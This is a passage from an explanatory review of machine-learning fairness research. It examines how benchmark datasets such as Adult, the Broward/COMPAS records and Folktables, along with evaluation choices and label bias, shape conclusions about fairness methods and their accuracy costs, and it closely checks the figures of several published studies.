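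Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by vote, and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. They report that error rates came close to equal across groups in all but two tasks, without any fairness method. The tasks included German Credit, the Taiwan credit card data and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. Adult was one of the two exceptions. On the Broward data, single logistic regressions had average false positive rates of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 12.9% and 11.1% under the better of the two voting schemes. Cooper and colleagues concluded that much of the unfairness in published experiments comes from judging a handful of unstable models, and that fairness methods are often unnecessary on these benchmarks.

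The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The paper defines false positive rates in the usual way, but its figures look like shares of everyone in a group, not of the people without the outcome. On Adult, it reports false negative rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. Other researchers' models for nearly the same data miss over 40% of high earners. If the 5.3% and 11.6% are shares of all women and all men, the two sets of results agree well, because only about a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners.

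If the Broward figures have the same problem, we can convert them to false positive rates by dividing by the share of defendants who had no new arrest. In ProPublica's original file, that share was 52% for non-white defendants and 61% for white defendants, so 14.7% and 12.6% become about 28% and 21%. The gap is then 7 or 8 points instead of 2. This is still much smaller than the 21-point gap ProPublica found in the COMPAS scores, but that gap compared white defendants only with Black defendants.

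Declining to predict also makes a result look better without solving the underlying problem. With random forests and the simpler voting scheme, the models would make no prediction for almost half of the Broward defendants. The reported error rates leave out those cases, which a judge would still have to decide. This doesn't affect the finding about instability, which doesn't depend on error rates. A team that compares two fairness methods by training each one a few times may be measuring little more than random variation.

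### Moving the line at $50,000

Some differences between datasets come from how their creators defined the task rather than from instability. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) studied the arbitrary $50,000 income cutoff in the Adult dataset. They rebuilt the dataset from the original survey with everyone's actual income, which gave them 49,531 records and let them set the cutoff anywhere.

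In 1994, about 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model can therefore be right about most Black people and most women by predicting that almost none of them earned that much. A standard logistic regression on the Adult dataset is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. A researcher who judged fairness by accuracy might conclude that the model favours the groups that employers have historically disadvantaged.

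Ding and colleagues moved the income cutoff in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and applied three fairness methods at each step. The first changes the data before training, the second adds a fairness constraint to the training, and the third adjusts each group's threshold afterwards. Equalizing the groups reduced accuracy much more with a cutoff near $25,000, which was close to the median income, than with one near $50,000. With the second method, meeting demographic parity harmed equal opportunity more as the cutoff rose. At the highest cutoffs, so few people counted as high earners that the researchers could hardly compare the methods on equal opportunity. Adult uses a $50,000 cutoff, so the hundreds of papers that relied on it tested methods at a point where equalizing the groups sacrificed unusually little accuracy.

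Results also vary by state. The researchers tested methods on Folktables, their successor to Adult, which comes from a much larger census survey and covers every state. The method that changes the data before training reduced the racial gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and nearly 5 in others. A model that met demographic parity in the state where the researchers trained it often did not meet it in others.

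They also compared training one model for the whole country with training a separate model for each state:

| | Accuracy | Gap between white and Black people in the share predicted to earn over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method, national | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| No fairness method, by state | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Data changed before training, national | 78.7% | 16.6 points |
| Data changed before training, by state | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
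| Thresholds adjusted, national | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| Thresholds adjusted, by state | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The dataset has over a million records, so sampling error is not an issue. The method that changes the data looks close to useless nationally, where it lowers accuracy by 3 points and narrows the gap by about 1 point. It does somewhat better state by state, but threshold adjustment works much better in both cases.

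The year of the data made less difference. Models trained on data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but their racial gaps barely changed, with or without a fairness method. Bigger and newer data didn't shrink the gaps. On the rebuilt 1994 data, an ordinary model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners. On the 2018 data, with about 1.6 million people, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 points to 14.8.

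### Sixty thousand ways to do one analysis

Researchers who agree on the dataset, the label and the year still have to make dozens of smaller decisions. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) uses multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology that involves running every reasonable version of an analysis instead of choosing one. The paper applies it to a Folktables task, which is to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute.

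They listed nine decisions that a developer would have to make, such as whether to drop small racial groups, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to use and where to put the threshold. Each decision had between two and five options, which made 61,440 combinations. They then listed three decisions about how to test the finished model:

- whether to compare each racial group separately or the majority with everyone else
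- whether groups dropped from the training data should count in the test
- whether to test on the full population or on part of it, for example only Los Angeles, or everyone except non-citizens

These gave 28 ways of testing each model. The researchers found that the same model could get very different fairness results depending on which one they used.

Merging minority groups can make a model look fairer without changing any of its predictions. In an invented example, a model correctly identifies 80% of the insured people in the white majority, 60% in one minority and 86% in another minority of the same size. The largest gap between the three groups is 26 points. When the two minorities are merged, their average is 73% and the gap shrinks to 7 points.

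A company with a discriminatory model could therefore search for a test that makes it look fair, which the researchers call fairness hacking. Honest researchers can produce the same effect by accident if they choose a test after seeing the results. Publishing the whole range of results or fixing the test in advance would make this much harder. The study covers a single task, so it can't show how wide the range typically is, but most of the decisions on the list come up in any dataset about people.

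### Seven methods on 44 datasets

*Bias Begins with Data*, the FairGround study, covers the most datasets of these comparisons. It tested seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five random splits for each combination, for a total of 5,440 models.

A large share of the methods had almost no effect, changing accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01 on scales from 0 to 1. Where a method made a difference, its rank varied considerably between datasets, and none of the seven consistently performed best. Three tended to rank well, but two of these had clear drawbacks. One, which learns a new representation of the data that hides group membership, sometimes failed to produce a usable model. The other, adversarial debiasing, often involved a sharp trade-off between fairness and predictive performance.

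The study also found that three of the seven methods never come first on Adult, the Broward data or German Credit, for either equalized odds or demographic parity. Across all 44 datasets, each of these three is the best method for equalized odds at least once. A researcher who used only the three popular datasets might reasonably have discarded methods that work well elsewhere. However, even equally good methods have far fewer chances to come first on three datasets than on 44, which makes the result less striking.

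The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. It includes ten versions of Folktables, four of German Credit, four of the Portuguese bank data and three of the Broward data, and nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. The researchers describe their results as illustrations, not definitive rankings. Still, if closely related datasets usually give similar results, a more varied collection would probably have made the rankings less stable.

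### What it is about a dataset that matters

A dataset's size mainly affects how certain a result is. In a small dataset like German Credit, the margin of error can be larger than the disparity a method is supposed to remove. More records make a comparison more precise but don't remove the disparity itself, as the census data show.

Other features of a dataset change the result itself. The same October 2026 paper trained its 18 classifiers on six datasets, so one method can be compared across them. The table compares logistic regression with no penalty for treating groups differently to the same method with the heaviest penalty. "Gap" means the difference between groups in the share who get a positive prediction.

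| Dataset and protected attribute | Accuracy without penalty | Gap without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese bank, marital status | 91.1% | 1.8 | 90.8% | 0.0 |
| Adult, race | 85.4% | 9.2 | 84.4% | 0.7 |
| Taiwan credit cards, sex | 80.9% | 1.0 | 80.1% | 0.5 |
| Shopping coupons, sex | 68.2% | 3.1 | 67.9% | 0.9 |
| Folktables income, race | 81.8% | 36.1 | 74.4% | 3.9 |
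| Broward data, race | 67.1% | 26.2 | 57.5% | 6.4 |

This method barely reduces accuracy on the first four datasets, but on the Broward data it lowers it by almost 10 points, far more than sampling error could explain, and still leaves a gap of 6 points.

Much of the contrast comes from how much the groups differ initially. In the Taiwan data, the model treats men and women almost identically before any fairness method is applied, so a method has little to correct and can't fail badly. In the Broward data, the recorded re-arrest rates of Black and white defendants are 12 percentage points apart, and a model has to change many predictions to flag both groups equally often. FairGround's results suggest that the gap in base rates affects some methods a great deal and others very little, so it can change how the methods rank as well as their trade-offs.

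It also matters how much a model improves on always predicting the most common outcome, which is hard to see from the percentages in the table. Predicting that no client will accept the Portuguese bank's offer is right 88.7% of the time, so logistic regression, at 91.1%, adds only 2.4 points. In the Broward test set, predicting no new arrest for everyone is right 52.9% of the time. Logistic regression improves on that by 14 points, and the heaviest penalty removes about two thirds of the improvement. In some tasks, there is little accuracy to lose. On the Folktables task of predicting whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, logistic regression is right 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.3% for always giving the same answer.

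A dataset's class balance affects how good a useless model looks. A model that predicts the more common outcome for everyone satisfies demographic parity perfectly. The class ratios in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* imply that such a model would be about 94% accurate on a larger dataset related to Adult, where one person in 16 has a high income, but only about 55% accurate on the Broward data. A method that gives nearly everyone the same prediction would therefore look excellent on the first dataset and poor on the second.

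The choice of protected attribute can matter as much as the choice of dataset. On Adult, Friedler and colleagues found that fairness methods generally left a larger disparity between men and women than between racial groups, because sex predicts income especially well in that dataset. In FairGround, the most consistently influential feature of a dataset was how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. Results reported on Adult are therefore incomplete unless the paper also names the protected attribute.

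### What held up across datasets

Fairness methods often helped, but by different amounts on different datasets. In the October 2026 paper, the heaviest penalty and reweighing each narrowed the gap on all six datasets. Reweighing gives some training examples more weight so that group and outcome are no longer related. It removed 37% of the gap on the coupon data but only 9% on Adult, so a result from one dataset is a poor guide to the size of the benefit on another.

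The strongest candidate for a general finding about fairness methods is that none beats the simplest one, which takes the best ordinary model and adjusts the threshold for each group. Ding and colleagues conjectured this for their census datasets, reasoning that a well-tuned model on these data is already close to the best possible, and that existing theory implies threshold adjustment is optimal for such a model.

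André Cruz and Moritz Hardt tested the idea more broadly in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), using thousands of models on several datasets. No other method they could evaluate achieved a better combination of accuracy and fairness than threshold adjustment. They argued that earlier papers reached different conclusions partly because those papers compared methods that were built on different underlying models or that removed different amounts of the disparity.

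Suppose a new method starts from a model with 82% accuracy and ends at 80% with a gap of 2 points. Threshold adjustment starts from a model with 79% accuracy and ends at 78% with no gap. The new method ends up 2 points more accurate, but it started 3 points ahead and didn't fully close the gap. If both had started from the same model and aimed for the same gap, threshold adjustment might have been more accurate.

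The October 2026 paper also offers some support for this. Its researchers left group-specific thresholds out of their comparison because, on three of the six datasets, these equalized the groups while lowering accuracy by at most 0.1 points. FairGround's results fit less well with this, since its threshold method is among the three that never come first on the popular datasets. But the study describes that method as group-specific thresholds in one place and labels it "calibrated equalized odds" in another, which is the usual name for the approach that Pleiss and colleagues found unsatisfying. It also ranks methods on one measure at a time, so a method can come first for fairness even if it makes predictions much less accurate.

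Threshold adjustment requires the decision-maker to know each person's group and apply a different standard to each group, which is often illegal or legally risky. Benchmarks don't measure this disadvantage. Some of the methods that threshold adjustment beats use the protected attribute only during training. An organisation that can't use race when it makes decisions has to choose among those methods, and their ranking still depends on the dataset.

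## Does making a risk score fairer make it less accurate?

In most benchmark comparisons, narrowing the gap between groups reduces accuracy somewhat. For a court, that loss would mean releasing some people who go on to commit crimes and jailing others who would not have. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) used the Broward data to estimate how many.

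### The cost in Broward County

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" models a court that weighs the violent crimes it prevents against the number of people it detains. With no fairness rule, the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk is above a single threshold. The paper proves that if the court must detain both races at equal rates, or have equal false positive rates for both, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each race.

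The proof for false positive rates works by swapping people within one group. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 10% risk of committing a violent crime while releasing others with a 50% risk. Releasing those ten removes nine false positives on average. The court can then detain 18 of the riskier people, which adds nine false positives on average and leaves the rate unchanged. It now holds eight more people and prevents eight more violent crimes on average, which is an improvement for any court that would detain one person to prevent one certain violent crime. When no such swaps remain, the group has a single risk threshold for detention.

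To estimate how much would be lost by making decisions fairer, the researchers used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants to build a model that predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model didn't use race and had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. They assumed the court would detain 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk. With a single risk threshold for everyone, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants not arrested for a violent crime in those two years, it would detain 32% and 14%.

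| Fairness rule | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Added violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The number of detainees is fixed, so each lower-risk person in jail takes the place of a riskier one. The cost is therefore

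added arrests = people swapped × average difference in their risk.

If the court detains Black and white defendants at equal rates, it detains about 170 people it would have released under a single threshold and releases about 170 others in their place. If 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested for violence, as in Corbett-Davies and Goel's later paper, about 210 of the people released under a single threshold had a violent arrest. A 9% increase is then about 19 more people with a violent arrest, or one for every nine swaps.

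Even that is probably too high for a pretrial decision, because the estimate counts two years of arrests, including those after the case had closed. The sample also kept people with a violent arrest even when their records covered less than two years, which is a version of the flaw Barenstein found in ProPublica's file.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues left the choice between safety and equal rates to policymakers. They noted, as Green later did, that courts could also reduce the harm by detaining fewer people.

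### Negligible costs in other programmes

Government agencies also use risk scores to decide whom to help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such settings:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail.
- San José, California, had too few inspectors to check all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
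- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- The fourth setting was hypothetical, and used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, to pick 1,000 requests at risk of going unfunded.

In each setting, the researchers measured accuracy as the share of people or projects on the list that actually had the problem. They measured fairness by comparing how much of each group's share in need the list reached. They then set a separate threshold for each group to equalize these rates without changing the length of the list, and tested the thresholds on later data.

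The original models all had large disparities. In Johnson County, the chosen models selected white people in need 40% to 100% more often than Black people in need. Separate thresholds made these rates nearly equal. In all four settings, the share of correct selections changed by no more than 1 percentage point, and no change was statistically significant.

Much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the Broward result comes from the choice of measure. On the rough figures above, about 35% of the people detained under a single threshold had a violent arrest, and equal detention rates would lower that to about 33%. Rodolfa and colleagues would have recorded a drop of about 2 percentage points, which sounds much smaller than a 9% increase in violent crime.

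Swapping people near a threshold also reduces accuracy only slightly, because their risks are similar. If a programme replaces 50 of the 500 people on its list with others whose risk is 5 percentage points lower, it loses two or three correct selections. The loss grows when groups differ so much that the programme has to select people far below its original threshold. A mistaken swap does more harm in a bail court, where it puts someone in jail, than in Johnson County, where it gives support to someone who needed it slightly less.

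In Johnson County, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so choosing carefully among them would not have been enough. The solution was to use separate thresholds for different groups, which a court or lender in the United States often can't do. These results weaken the popular argument that fairness doesn't have to reduce accuracy because developers can choose the least discriminatory of many equally accurate models.

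### When the records are wrong

Both studies measured accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records contain label bias, a fairer model can appear less accurate even when it better predicts what people actually did.

Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 40 who reoffend, but police catch all 40 in group A and only 20 in group B. A model that matches the police records exactly flags 40 people in A and 20 in B. A fairness rule makes it flag 40 people in each group.

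| Model | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy about offending |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 100% | 90% |
| Flags 40 in each group, finding the 20 missed offenders | 90% | 100% |
| Flags 40 in each group, choosing the extra 20 at random | 90% | 85% |

In the last row, only five of the 20 extra people are offenders, so the fairness rule makes the model worse by either measure. Knowing that the groups offend at the same rate helps only if the model can identify the offenders the police missed.

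Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested whether fairness reduces accuracy on data simulated from the Broward records. They generated true labels that were unrelated to the protected attribute, then corrupted some of them to imitate label bias. When they enforced fairness more strongly, accuracy fell when measured against the corrupted labels but rose when measured against the true ones. They also proposed a training method that penalises the squared difference between two groups' average predictions. The penalty needs no labels, so the method can also learn from people with no recorded outcome.

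The simulation assumes that the groups are truly equal, and Wick and colleagues say their conclusions don't apply where that is false. The simulation therefore shows that the trade-off can be an illusion, but not that it is one in Broward County. Reviewers at NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, liked its ideas but found the experiments weak.

The results also depend on the kind of bias in the data. Most of the fairness methods in the simulation handled label bias but failed when the training sample was skewed. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and found the opposite for reweighing, which corrected a skewed sample but not biased labels. A developer who doesn't know which kind of bias the records have could easily choose the wrong method.

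*ABCFair* (2024) tests this on a real school performance dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when tested on those labels. On the unbiased labels, fairer models were more accurate, and the methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse. This is a single dataset, and the same check isn't possible on the Broward data because they have no second label.

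### Adding up the unfairness

A different way to ask whether fairness costs accuracy is to add up several kinds of unfairness at once. Elzayn and Goldin proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the total depends on how accurate the score is. They call the equation an accounting identity:

total unfairness = MSE × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it).

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. The total on the left adds the gaps in calibration between two groups to the gaps in their average scores among people with the same outcome. Gaps get more weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The score must be calibrated for the population as a whole, but it need not be calibrated within each group.

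ProPublica's original counts show how it works. Treat the higher-risk label as a score of 0.62 and the low-risk label as 0.32, the shares of Black and white defendants with each label who had a new arrest. The MSE is then 0.226. Black defendants were 66.3% of the people with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one, a difference of 0.116. Multiplying gives 0.0263, and the four familiar gaps add up to the same total:

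| Gap between Black and white defendants | Size in points | Contribution, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests among people rated higher risk | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| New arrests among people rated low risk | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Share flagged among people with a new arrest | 19.7 | 6.2 |
| Share flagged among people with no new arrest | 21.4 | 8.5 |
| Total | | 26.3 |

If a court equalized the two error rates without changing the MSE, the first two rows would have to contribute all 26.3 thousandths, more than twice what they do now. If the score also became less accurate, those rows would have to contribute even more. A more accurate score would reduce the total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements.

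That description is true of the total, but it can mislead anyone who cares about one particular gap. A useless score that gave everyone a 47% risk would have a total of 28.9 thousandths, only slightly worse than COMPAS. All of it would be miscalibration, and the false positive rates would be equal. So someone who mainly objects to unequal false positive rates could still have to give up accuracy. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel in the identity, so a small total doesn't guarantee small gaps.

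Elzayn and Goldin checked the equation on the Broward data, Adult, German Credit and the Portuguese bank data. They trained four types of model on a growing number of facts about each person. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell almost exactly as the equation predicts. Since the equation is a proven identity, this mainly shows that sampling error doesn't cause large departures from it in datasets of these sizes.

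In their second experiment, fairness methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also often lowered accuracy, which raised the total unfairness. When the researchers penalised the gap in scores among people with the outcome, the gap among people without it also shrank on some datasets. On the Broward data, the second gap reversed direction.

### Does fairness cost nothing at all?

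The identity takes the recorded outcomes as given. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that most claims that fairness reduces accuracy make this mistake. Courts want to know who will commit a violent crime, but COMPAS predicts new arrests, which are racially biased. A fairness constraint can therefore make the score less accurate about arrests without making it less accurate about violent crime. They say the constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests.

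The reasoning is sound and close to that of Wick and colleagues. The evidence for applying it to COMPAS is much weaker.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first estimate how much race itself raises a COMPAS score. They report that Black defendants' scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. They use three methods for this estimate. One weights people so that the Black and non-Black groups look alike on the recorded facts. Another matches similar people of different races, and the third, a causal forest, compares scores within many small groups of similar people.

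They say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables doesn't include it. Criminal history is an input to COMPAS and differs by race in Broward, so some of the effect they attribute to race could come from criminal history. They do list the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the score, so controlling for it could hide part of a real effect.

Even the size of the effect is unclear. The estimates range from 0.124 to 0.190. The appendix gives the outcome as the score from 1 to 10, which would make the estimates fractions of a point, or 3% to 5% of the average score of 3.6. The reported standard errors of about 0.015 also fit a ten-point scale better than a yes-or-no rating, for which 60,789 records should give errors of about 0.004.

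Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's second claim is that AI makes the bias worse. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in ProPublica's data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a model trained on that data. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai treat the data as COMPAS's training data, when it records scores that COMPAS had already given. Their model appears to be learning to predict those scores, so the comparison can't show that COMPAS amplified a bias in its own training data.

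Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can by itself widen a gap between groups. Suppose COMPAS gives high scores to 60% of young people and 20% of older people. A model that uses only age will predict high scores for all the young people and none of the older people. If 70% of Black defendants and 40% of others are young, Black defendants are 1.33 times as likely as others to have a high score, but 1.75 times as likely to be predicted to have one.

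The third part of the evidence concerns accuracy. With demographic parity imposed, the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for Black defendants, but this seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's scores. To see what happened to predictions of re-arrest, the researchers used Barenstein's corrected data. Their tables cover 1,244 people, of whom 441 had a new arrest. "Positive" in those tables means low risk, the reverse of the definition earlier in the article. Read that way, they give these results:

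| Model | Flagged as high risk | Accuracy on re-arrest | Re-arrested people labelled low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before demographic parity | 300 | 74.2% | 231 |
| With demographic parity | 23 | 65.9% | 421 |
| Before equalized odds | 431 | 76.5% | 151 |
| With equalized odds | 219 | 75.9% | 261 |

The parity model achieves equality by flagging almost nobody. It is barely more accurate than predicting no arrest for everyone, which would be right 64.5% of the time. It flags 277 fewer people than the original model, with 190 fewer among those who had a new arrest and 87 fewer among those who did not. Even if none of the 87 had offended without being arrested, the parity model could match the original's accuracy at predicting offending only if at least 52 of the 190 were innocent of any new offence, which would be a very high rate of false arrest.

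Arrests could also be biased because police miss more white offenders. Correcting for that would mean flagging more white people, but the parity model cut the number of non-Black people it flagged from 82 to 9. On Barenstein's corrected counts, Black and white defendants would have reoffended equally often if police had missed 29% of white reoffenders and no Black ones. Exact parity might then be justified, but a model that flags almost nobody would still miss nearly all the offenders.

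Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could reply that most of these arrests were not for violence. That is a good reason to predict violence instead, but it doesn't support the accuracy claim, because violent arrests are so rare that any model that flags almost nobody looks accurate.

The equalized odds result is better evidence for their view. The constraint reduced the gap between the false positive rates of Black and other defendants from 17 points to 5, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. However, the model also flagged half as many people and missed 110 more of those who were arrested again. Corbett-Davies et al. and Rodolfa et al. avoided this problem by keeping the number of people selected the same.

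The article cites Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou's earlier study of 2019 mortgage applications as a second case with equivalent results. A fairness method reduced the racial gap in predicted approvals from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Predicted approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by 6% for applicants of other races. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, and by almost 15 points for Black applicants.

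Accuracy here means agreement with lenders' decisions. The mortgage disclosure records don't include repayment, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the outcome as similarity to people who repaid their loans. The extra "false positives" are applicants the model approved but a lender had refused, so the study can't show whether approving them would have been a mistake.
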